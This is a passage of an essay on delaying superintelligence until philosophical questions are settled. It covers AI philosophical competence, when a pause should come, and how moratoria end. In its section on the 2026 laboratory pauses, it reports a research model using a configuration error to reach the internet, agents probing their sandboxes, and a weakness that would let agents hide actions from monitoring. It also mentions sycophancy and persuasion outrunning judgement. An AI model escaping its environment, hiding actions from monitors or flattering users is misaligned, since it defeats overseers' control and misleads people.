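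Bentham's Bulldog describes a procedure he calls the escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and developers train the AIs to earn better marks. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after. The procedure works as long as each grader can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, much as readers can tell that Parfit is very good without being able to write like him.

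When Adelstein appeared on Forethought's podcast, its host Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. One reason for doubt is that small errors add up. If each round has a 95 per cent chance of rewarding a real improvement over a convincing imitation, and the rounds are independent, the chance that ten rounds in a row succeed is only about 60 per cent. Another danger raised on the podcast is that people will select against moral conclusions that strike them as weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Graders in Aristotle's Athens, for example, might well have marked down an AI that condemned slavery. Adelstein himself allows that an ideal follower of Kant might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case the process would have more than one possible endpoint.

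He thinks the most promising plan may be one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, such as relying more on intuition or preferring simpler theories. They would test which does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. The plan fails if the two kinds of question call for different ways of reasoning. A system could become an excellent forecaster by fitting simple theories to data and still start from the wrong intuitions about ethics.

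Shulman's plan cannot satisfy the resolution standard even if it works, because the superintelligences have to exist before they can answer anything. The plan suits someone who would build them first and withhold power from them until they have answered the questions.

AIs may gain some philosophical ability without any special plan. In another exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant distinguished weak philosophical competence from strong. Weak competence means reasoning well about complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a proposed AI would do something that informed humans would regard as terrible. The participant expected AIs to have a fair amount of it before they become strongly superintelligent, because it is useful and developers can select for it in simplified settings where they know the truth. The participant made no such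 forecast about strong competence, which extends to questions like those of metaethics that seem to have no factual test at all.

The other participant gave a 30 or 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, assuming it did what its makers intended. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 27 per cent chance that AI philosophical competence would be solved within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in every area. Both figures date from when OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the leading model. They are guesses about an unusual question, and AI has changed a great deal since.

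### Mathematics pulls ahead

Wei Dai fears that AI will be worse at philosophy than at other intellectual work because of how developers train it. If a model produces a thousand attempts at a calculus problem, a computer can pick out the correct ones for developers to train the model on. Nobody can sort a thousand essays on personal identity this way. The participant who gave odds of 30 or 40 per cent pointed to o1, which improved far more on calculus and chemistry than on free-response writing.

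James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), makes this more precise by distinguishing two ways a model can benefit from extra computing on a single task. Early reasoning models such as o1 seem to have stopped improving once they had used about as much computing as the most they had used on any one task in training. Some newer models keep improving past that point, so one that never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in training might still improve at a million or more. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

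He expects the largest gains in fields where a model can easily recognise small steps forward, such as mathematics and computer security. If so, a company that spent thousands of times the usual amount on a famous open theorem could reasonably hope for a proof, while the same spending on the ethics of digital minds might only produce a longer essay. He also expects the method to spread to new fields as AIs learn to notice finer differences in quality. How fast AI philosophy improves would then depend heavily on how well AIs can judge an argument.

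*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranked AI models by how well they judge philosophy. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3. The ranking did not support the paper's concern that commercial models would be poor judges of philosophy, for example because safety training might make them less willing to question widely accepted ideas, as philosophers constantly need to do. The models still made bad mistakes, and showing them a few examples first helped them avoid only some.

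So philosophical judgement seems to improve along with general ability, which counts against the idea that AI is making no progress in philosophy. But Wei Dai's claim is about relative speed, and a model can get better at judging arguments every year while improving faster at mathematics. The ranking does not compare the two rates, and companies have since replaced the models in it.

Tests of models' moral reasoning have had mixed results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reviews several from 2025. One of them, MoReBench, scored models against rubrics written by people and found the models still limited at working through moral problems step by step and at handling several moral outlooks. In another, EgoNormia, models that process video were far worse than people at judging what is appropriate in everyday scenes. But Kilov and colleagues found that under favourable conditions, judges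 rated models' moral reasoning at a human level or better. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also reports experiments suggesting that part of the difference comes from how models are prompted. With better prompting, even some small models did well on the four abilities tested, which include weighing considerations to reach a recommendation.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark to test how well a model understands different views of what law is and how well it applies them in legal reasoning. These views affect how judges read statutes, so two judges with the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments. Examiners can mark the model's answers fairly because a given philosophy of law supports some readings of a statute better than others. But a model could get full marks without being able to tell which philosophy of law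 is right.

All these tests depend on human judgement at some point, so they work best up to about the human level. Graders may mark a model down for pointing out a flaw they have all missed. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. Readers can make that comparison today because professional philosophers are still better than the models. Once philosophers are no longer better, it will be much harder to tell whether a model has improved or merely become more convincing.

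### Pause now or pause later

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argues in a discussion with Wei Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum that if AI will soon be a useful philosopher, time spent in a pause would be far more productive after that point than before it. Davidson thinks a pause would do much more good, "plausibly by 10x", for the problems Wei Dai wants it to address if it came when AI could already help a lot. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, though he called his view very tentative and would still prefer an early pause to none.

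He thinks political support for pausing is limited and should be used when a pause would achieve the most. He believes a pause shortly after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have produced almost nothing useful. People who sat through a fruitless pause might also refuse another.

Wei Dai asked why there could be only one pause. A first pause could create institutions and a precedent for later ones. If it lasted until people could build AIs that were aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy, those AIs would also make later pauses more productive. He accepted that if humanity has the willpower for only one short pause, the best time for it is unclear.

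Wei Dai and Davidson disagree about how an early pause would affect the chance of a later one. Suppose an early pause produces one unit of philosophical progress and a later pause, with AI's help, produces ten. Let *q* be the chance of a later pause without an early one, and *r* the chance with one. The expected progress is 1 + 10*r* units with the early pause and 10*q* without it, so the early pause is better unless it lowers the chance of a later one by more than ten percentage points. If it raises that chance, as Wei Dai expects, it is clearly better even on Davidson's figure of ten. If it makes the world less willing to pause again, as Davidson fears, it could easily be worse. This calculation leaves out the other downsides of a pause.

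Davidson also doubted that the condition for ending the first pause could be met during it. He thought current AIs could not yet match human philosophers and strategists, so people might be unable to build philosophically competent AIs at today's level of capability. If that requires more capable systems, the pause would prevent the work needed to end it. He suggested slowing down instead, because developers could then keep learning from each new system for the same total delay.

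Davidson and Wei Dai are closer on how fast AI philosophy could go. Davidson expects AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding but more than most of science, where researchers have to wait for experiments. Wei Dai, replying to someone else on the forum, called it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science and technology, for the same reason. They still disagree about whether the AIs' philosophical work will be any good. Davidson thinks AIs have done fairly well at philosophy so far, but he concedes that they won't speed it up at all if they can't do it properly.

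Wei Dai's worst case is that AI sets philosophy back. An AI might become much better at producing persuasive arguments than at finding true conclusions. It might also convince people that their own bad ideas are good. Users already report milder versions of this, such as sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters its user, and "AI psychosis", where long conversations with a chatbot feed a person's delusions. Philosophers have no proof checker, so if AI doubled the number of good arguments in print but multiplied the persuasive bad ones by a hundred, readers would be worse off.

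A commenter on LessWrong considers this a special case of a wider problem. Developers who train models on human approval risk getting economic policies that look good but are harmful, and the same can happen with philosophy. The commenter would rather work on training that rewards honesty and competence in general. If that succeeds, philosophy benefits without a separate programme, and a pause devoted to ordinary safety research would help with both problems. But trainers must be able to recognise competence before they can reward it, and they find that hardest in philosophy.

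The dispute is more about when to pause than about the stakes. William MacAskill has estimated that even if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value. But according to Wei Dai, MacAskill wants a pause after human-level AI arrives and does not support one now. Wei Dai replies that some opportunities exist only early in the transition to advanced AI. A pause now could let people influence whether the first human-level AIs criticise their users' moral reasoning or flatter them. Once billions of people rely on those systems for advice, it may be too late to change this.

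Someone also asked Wei Dai what he would do if there were no pause and he had a billion dollars to spend on AI labour at the critical time. He said it would depend on what the AIs were good at. He thinks humans are terrible at high-level strategy as well as philosophy, so he might start by asking a strategically competent AI what questions he should be asking. He now thinks strategic competence may matter more than philosophical competence. The two are connected, because an AI that recommends a strategy needs some view of what the strategy is for. Forethought's interview with him discusses them together in considering whether the wisdom of frontier AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

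### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nick Bostrom makes the best-developed argument for a late pause. He argues that AI developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He bases this on when he expects safety research to speed up and slow down. The table sets out his phases.

| Phase | Length | Pace of safety progress | Reason |
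|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | until AGI is possible | moderate | researchers have only earlier systems and theory |
| 2a: just after | weeks to months | very fast | they can study and modify the real system |
| 2b | about a year | fast | the easiest fixes are done, but advanced AI helps |
| 2c | several years | about as in phase 1 | the tractable problems are running out |
| 2d | indefinite | very slow | only fundamental research remains |

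He calls the burst of progress at the start of phase 2 a "safety windfall". Because it comes so early, the best pause in many of his scenarios lasts months or a few years, and in some it is better to hurry through phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Much of this depends on having the real system to examine, since an engineer can't look for a dangerous tendency in a network that nobody has trained. Philosophers can work on the moral status of digital minds before any exist, and people have studied the nature of mind and value for more than two thousand years without an AI. They have presumably found most of the easy insights already, so on the oldest questions human philosophers may have been in something like phase 2d for a long time. The arrival of a new system would not by itself bring them a windfall.

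AI could still produce a burst of progress like the one in Bostrom's table by supplying labour, which is the other part of his explanation. A capable system might compare every published theory of consciousness within a week and find contradictions that no human had time to look for. Progress might then slow down once the remaining disagreements depended on intuitions. Forethought's Stefan Torges suggests another limit in the subtitle of his essay *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026): "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people have to live with a new value for years before they can tell whether they endorse it, faster arguments will shorten only part of the process.

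Bostrom's picture fits Wei Dai's condition better than it fits philosophy as a whole. Philosophical competence is a property of a particular AI, so examiners need the system itself to measure it, and researchers might well learn more about it in the first months after building a capable system than in the ten years before. This supports pausing once such a system exists, for anyone who wants competent AIs. It gives much less support to someone who wants humans to solve population ethics first, since that work can start at any time and hurrying through phase 1 would cut it short.

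The pause lengths Bostrom recommends don't apply here, because his calculations leave out most of the questions at issue. He limits the paper to what he calls mundane considerations and excludes, among other things, digital minds with moral status, infinite ethics and unconventional decision theories, though he regards them as important. A pause of a few months might be long enough to find out whether a system is likely to kill everyone but far too short to work out what it should be asked to do.

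In one version of his model, developers test the system at intervals and launch sooner if it keeps passing. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent risk, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail, so developers learn something from each result. Nobody has shown that any test of philosophical competence works this way at the level that matters. If an AI's skill at persuasion grows faster than its judgement, an AI that is worse at philosophy could be more likely to pass.

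## Whether a delay with a condition attached would end

When Bostrom calculates how long a pause should last, he assumes that whoever starts it can also end it. Step 3 of the objection is partly about what happens if they can't. Taken literally, a standard that nobody can meet forbids superintelligence forever. But governments sometimes lift a ban when nobody has met its condition, and sometimes keep one long after somebody has, so whether a delay ends depends on politics as well as philosophy.

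### Habit and the veto

In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson made a political argument against the long reflection. He points out that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small choices that tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. A society that wanted to avoid irreversible steps for centuries would have to control these choices as well as rockets and weapons laboratories. Hanson thinks this would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does, and that the result would deserve to be called a world government.

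He doubts that such a regime would end. People who spent their lives in a static world of discussion about values would get used to it, and many would come to think it ideal. If the rules require a strong consensus before humanity moves on, any small group that prefers the status quo can prevent the regime from ending, perhaps forever.

This argument depends more on people getting used to a ban than on opponents of change being able to block repeal. Suppose they can usually block it, so that a ban has only a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. The chance that it is still in force after a century is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, less than 1 per cent. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 5 per cent but halves every ten years as people get used to the ban. The chance that it never ends is then nearly one half. A ban is likely to be permanent only if the yearly chance of repeal keeps falling quickly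 towards zero. Hanson gives a reason it might fall, but nobody knows how fast.

Toby Ord, who also supports a long reflection, hopes to avoid a world government. He guesses that humanity could secure its survival with the few binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. During the reflection, he wants people to hold back from bold steps that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. Hanson would say that ordinary social change can also lock in parts of the future.

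Another defender of the idea agreed with Hanson that a long reflection would be rather dystopian, but thought the likely alternatives, which include AI destroying humanity, were worse. They added that most of history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, so people seem well suited to a static society. That makes the reflection sound more bearable, but it also supports Hanson's fear, because comfortable people have less reason to leave. Hanson replied that he would prefer even an unregulated world of software copies of human minds, which he describes in *The Age of Em*, to an eternal reflection. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about what a good future is, and better institutions would not resolve that.

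Hanson's argument applies less well to the resolution standard than to the long reflection. A ban on superintelligence holds back one technology and leaves people free to change how they work, marry and govern themselves. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. But the difference shrinks as the ban gets longer. According to Bostrom, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI. If computers keep getting cheaper, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller groups to enforce the same rule. After a century, they might need the kind of powers that worry Hanson.

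### Why anyone would stop

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could run a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years. The project might become an end in itself. He also doubts that it would reach a single answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he suggests that some good ways of life exclude each other. Athens gave its citizens broad political participation, while Sparta demanded military service and gave power to kings and an aristocracy. If several such ways are worth choosing, a delay that lasts until everyone converges on one will never end.

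But much of Stocker's essay is about the opposite danger, that the reflection would collapse early. People would have to give up gains from new technology for the sake of descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be in its self-interest, and every group would know that the others had this incentive. The more likely a breach becomes, the less anyone can expect to gain by waiting, which makes a breach more likely still. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold the agreement together. Creating them would be the kind of momentous decision that people wanted to think about first.

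A delay that rivals break after thirty years may be a failure, but it isn't a permanent ban, so this danger counts against step 3. People with strong reasons to break an agreement also have strong reasons to vote against it. A delay could last for ever only if its enforcers were strong enough to stop cheats and beyond the control of voters. People who design a delay therefore face a trade-off, because a delay that countries can easily leave is unlikely to become permanent but may collapse before it achieves anything.

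Stocker thinks the best answer to his worries about collapse is that the reflection might be short. He cites an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental computations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. If philosophy only needs more computation, such a machine might finish in days, long before anyone got used to waiting. But the resolution standard forbids building the machine before the philosophy is solved.

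Other critics expect the long reflection to be a great stagnation, in which people think worse because so little is at stake. People who misread the world tend to fail in war and commerce, and careful reasoning helps engineers succeed. In a society without growth or competition, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because they help a group demand a larger share of a fixed supply of goods. Japan shut itself off from most of the world for more than two centuries, and one of these critics knows of no great advance that resulted. If the critics are right, a longer wait could leave people further from the answers and less able to recognise them.

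MacAskill would keep at least one source of evidence from outside the debate. He wants different societies to try different ways of living, and he wants people to be able to move fairly freely between them, so that migration gives some indication of which societies are better. The critics reply that a society can be pleasant because it lives off its neighbours. MacAskill also wants to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others, which might mean limiting migration to the most popular countries.

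The stagnation argument depends on how much activity a delay would stop. Even its proponents admit that the long reflection might allow economic growth, at least until people on one planet ran short of resources. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep competing and engineers keep building, with help from ordinary AI systems. People would be poorer than they might have been, but they would still find out quickly when they were wrong about most practical matters.

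### How a short moratorium can harden

A pause of a few months doesn't need a world government, but it could become a lasting ban. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and letting this happen would be one way to implement it badly. The agency enforcing the ban would have staff whose jobs depend on it. Researchers who couldn't continue their work would move to other fields, so fewer people would press for the work to resume. A minister who lifted the ban would be blamed for any accident, but hardly anyone would blame her for cures that went undiscovered because she kept it.

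Companies and armies stand to gain a great deal from advanced AI, so they would also lobby to lift the ban for as long as they expected to benefit. Some past moratoria ended quickly, but not all did.

Biologists ended one of the best-known research moratoria in less than a year. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that an altered bacterium might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. At that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes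 of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

The biologists had several advantages. The people who asked for the pause wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they didn't want to prolong it. They had also called for a meeting to decide what came next. Above all, they replaced the question of whether to allow the work with smaller questions about which precautions each kind of experiment needed, rather than waiting for proof that the work was safe.

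The ban on commercial whaling has lasted much longer. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting catch limits that would protect whale stocks, and the commission accepted the method in 1994. But its members never agreed on the inspection system meant to go with it, and the moratorium is still in force. Changing it requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

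This is close to what Hanson describes. A minority of just over a quarter can keep the ban in place, and many governments came to oppose commercial whaling on principle, whatever the state of the stocks. Progress on the scientific question then mattered much less than the members had expected in 1982. Norway lodged an objection and resumed commercial whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Whether the ban's survival is a failure is also a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks killing whales is wrong can say that governments had a good reason to start the moratorium, and that their later opposition to whaling on principle is a better reason to keep it.

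### Building an end into the delay

The whaling commission had set a date to review its ban, but its members only had to reconsider it. When they failed to agree, the ban continued. A legislature that wants a delay to end can reverse this default by having the ban expire on a fixed date unless enough members vote to renew it.

The default can matter as much as the members' opinions. Suppose 60 per cent want to end a ban and 40 per cent want to keep it. If lifting it requires a three-quarters vote, the ban stays. If it expires unless a majority renews it, the ban ends. Hanson's small group can block the end of a delay only if the rules require broad consensus to end it, and the people who write the rules can choose different ones.

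Expiry dates have two weaknesses. Renewal can become a habit, as with the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, which American presidents have renewed every year since. The date may also arrive before the danger has passed. Supporters of caution have good reason to dislike a rule that lets companies launch a dangerous system because a parliament was deadlocked when the delay expired. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by making renewal easy at first and harder later, for instance by requiring a simple majority for ten years and two-thirds after that.

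Lawmakers can also set a stopping condition, which states what would end the delay. "Until inspectors can account for every large data centre" is a useful condition because both sides could tell whether it had been met. With "until humanity is wise enough", people could decide whether it had been met based on whether they already wanted the delay to end.

Somebody also has to decide whether the condition has been met. A panel drawn from AI companies might declare success too early, while a panel of philosophers, who are used to open questions, might never declare it. The voting rule can matter as much as the membership. If each of twelve members independently has an 80 per cent chance of being satisfied, there is about a 7 per cent chance that all twelve will be, but about a 98 per cent chance that at least seven will. Real members influence each other, which would narrow the gap, but requiring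 unanimity would still make the delay much harder to end.

Governments could apply these devices to a philosophical condition. For example, a law might forbid superintelligence until experts have resolved certain questions about consciousness or until twenty years have passed, whichever comes first. This delay would end unless the government renewed it. But if the twenty years ran out first, people could build superintelligence with the questions still open, which the resolution standard forbids. Supporters of the standard therefore have to decide whether they care more about keeping it or about ensuring that the delay ends.

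In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a much shorter legal delay that would end by default. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he suggests that after a large gain in capability, companies should wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait.

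### Letting test results decide

Developers can decide in advance how they will respond to evidence instead of setting a date. In the version of Bostrom's model that includes safety tests, developers have a system capable of AGI but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. They consider these equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 per cent. Safety work gradually lowers the true risk, and the developers run a new test each time it has fallen by another fifth. If the risk at the time of a test is *r*, the system fails with probability *r* and otherwise passes.

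Even a crude test can change the estimate of the risk a lot. The table leaves out the safety work done between tests and shows how the average estimate changes under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

| Test results so far | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One pass | about 20% |
| Two passes | about 12% |
| One failure | about 80% |

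The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that developers following this policy typically launch within a year or two unless the system was very risky to begin with. In some of his scenarios the tests shorten the expected wait, and in others they lower the risk at launch. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

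A conditional policy can become a permanent ban. In one of Bostrom's simpler models, the best choice is never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. Few people who accept the model would call this a defect, because if every attempt to make a system safe has failed, the original reason for waiting still applies. Anyone who objects that such a delay has no end needs to show that launching the system would be better.

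It would be hard to use a policy like this for philosophy, because no accepted test shows that a philosophical answer is right. A test provides information only if right and wrong answers have different chances of passing. Suppose a panel of reviewers would approve a correct theory of consciousness 70 per cent of the time, and a clever but mistaken one just as often. Their approval wouldn't change the probability that the theory is correct, and more panels of the same kind wouldn't help. Developers would have to launch at once or wait for ever, depending on what they believed before the tests began.

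Testing is more promising if people only need to know enough for the next decision, since supporters of rival theories can compare what their theories recommend. It could also partly establish whether AIs meet Wei Dai's condition that they be philosophically competent, because examiners could use cases with agreed answers to rule out clearly incompetent systems.

### Two calls for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely pessimistic about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with present methods, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. Their proposal is therefore an indefinite delay rather than a permanent ban, at least in intention.

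The intentions behind a ban would not bind later governments. A treaty without an end date keeps a ban in force until the parties agree to change it, as with the whaling moratorium. If genetically enhanced researchers announced in 2080 that they could build superintelligence safely, some governments might distrust them, and others might prefer a world without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an expiry date would be reckless if they are right about the danger. Someone who thinks that superintelligence built too early would kill everyone should accept a substantial risk that the ban lasts too long.

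The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is more explicit about what would end a ban. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

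Neither condition requires anyone to solve philosophy. Surveys of scientists could measure consensus about safety, and polls or referendums could measure public support. Both conditions could hold while people still disagree about consciousness and population ethics, although the public might well consider such questions before giving its support.

The statement is a single sentence and doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, which country's public has to agree, or who would judge. Whoever writes the law would have to settle those details. If the law counted 60 per cent of relevant scientists as a consensus, the ban might end fairly soon after a technical breakthrough, but if it required 95 per cent, a small group of doubters could keep the ban in force. The public could also refuse after the scientists had agreed. The signatories would presumably accept that, since they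 asked for public support as a separate condition.

### The laboratory pauses of 2026

Two AI companies put off training in the autumn of 2026, both citing security and control. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and cut off internet access. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

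OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was fixed. In a separate pilot review, outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The pause shows that a company can stop and restart quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the danger had passed.

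On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research inside the company has continued.

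The delay was still in progress at the start of December 2026. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The delay therefore has a provisional end date, and Anthropic itself decides whether the condition for ending it has been met. The company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

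Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants governments to require. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, the company will wait 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. UNN attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to commercial pressure. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the period.

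On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz describes these as evolving limits, accompanied by shared safety standards. A limit that can rise delays the capabilities above it, so someone will have to decide when to raise it and on what evidence.

The companies' experience is weak evidence about whether a government's ban would end. A company can restart training whenever it chooses, and it loses ground to competitors while it waits, so its pause is more likely to be too short than too long. If a treaty stopped every company at once, no company would lose ground to the others or be able to end the pause by itself.

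Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants a longer delay than these pauses provide, though it is still short by the philosophers' standards. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He has changed his mind about slowing down because of current models, but he says that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wants time for the public to deliberate about how to use AI, though he doesn't make progress depend on what they conclude.

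In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice a safety problem in time and then keep this promise. He also asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, Amodei's objection is mainly to pausing alone. Otherwise, he needs to argue that even a pause everyone observed would do more harm than good.

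## Deaths and lost benefits during a delay

Step 4 of the objection holds that never building superintelligence is worse than building it with the philosophical questions open. The most direct support for this claim is the number of people who would die during a delay, even one that ends on time. Bostrom puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day. He expects that if a superintelligence did what people want, it would cure every disease and restore old people to youthful health, making most of those deaths preventable.

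Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. She has no safe option, because the disease will probably kill her if she refuses surgery. Writers who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette assume that people who refuse to play are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

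### A simple count

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that a successful launch would have saved all of them and that a failed one would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. A one-year delay then loses 62 million lives and saves an expected 8.2 billion multiplied by the reduction in the risk of failure. The two are equal when the risk falls by about 0.76 percentage points, which is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion. A year of safety work that cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 9 therefore saves more lives than the delay loses, but a year that cuts it only to 9.5 per cent does not.

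The count is crude because it treats everyone who dies during the delay as someone an earlier launch would have saved, but if the launch fails they die anyway. At a 50 per cent risk, launching without delay would save only half of the 62 million on average, so the break-even point falls to about 0.38 percentage points. The count also treats all deaths alike. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, but a catastrophe would also kill children with seventy years ahead of them. That difference matters a great deal if the new medicine gives old people only five more years, but little if it gives them centuries. The count also leaves out everyone who might be born later.

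Deaths during a delay aren't enough on their own to rule out every delay. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of it each year, the first year lowers it by five percentage points, which is far more than is needed to outweigh that year's deaths. But the reductions get smaller as the risk falls. Once it is down to 5 per cent, another year removes only half a percentage point, while people keep dying at the same rate.

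### Launching now or never

Bostrom replaces the count of deaths with a count of expected years of life, beginning with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the chance stays constant, a person can expect to live 1/*m* more years. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> stand for how good a year of life is before and after. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it offers an expected (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>, and never launching offers *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>. Launching is better when

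*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>).

He assumes people would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes 1,400 years with it, because healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that chance for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. The table shows the highest risk at which launching still raises expected quality-adjusted years of life.

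| Years left after a successful launch | Life no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, medicine improves but people still age. By this measure, launching superintelligence would be worth a one-in-three chance of immediate death even if it added only 20 years to the average life.

Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. Critics reply that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. If every failed launch left people alive for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as a successful future would be good, the highest tolerable chance of failure would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

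The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten could get the treatments, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 77 per cent. But the other nine would face the same risk of death without any benefit, so any risk would be too high for them.

### How long to wait

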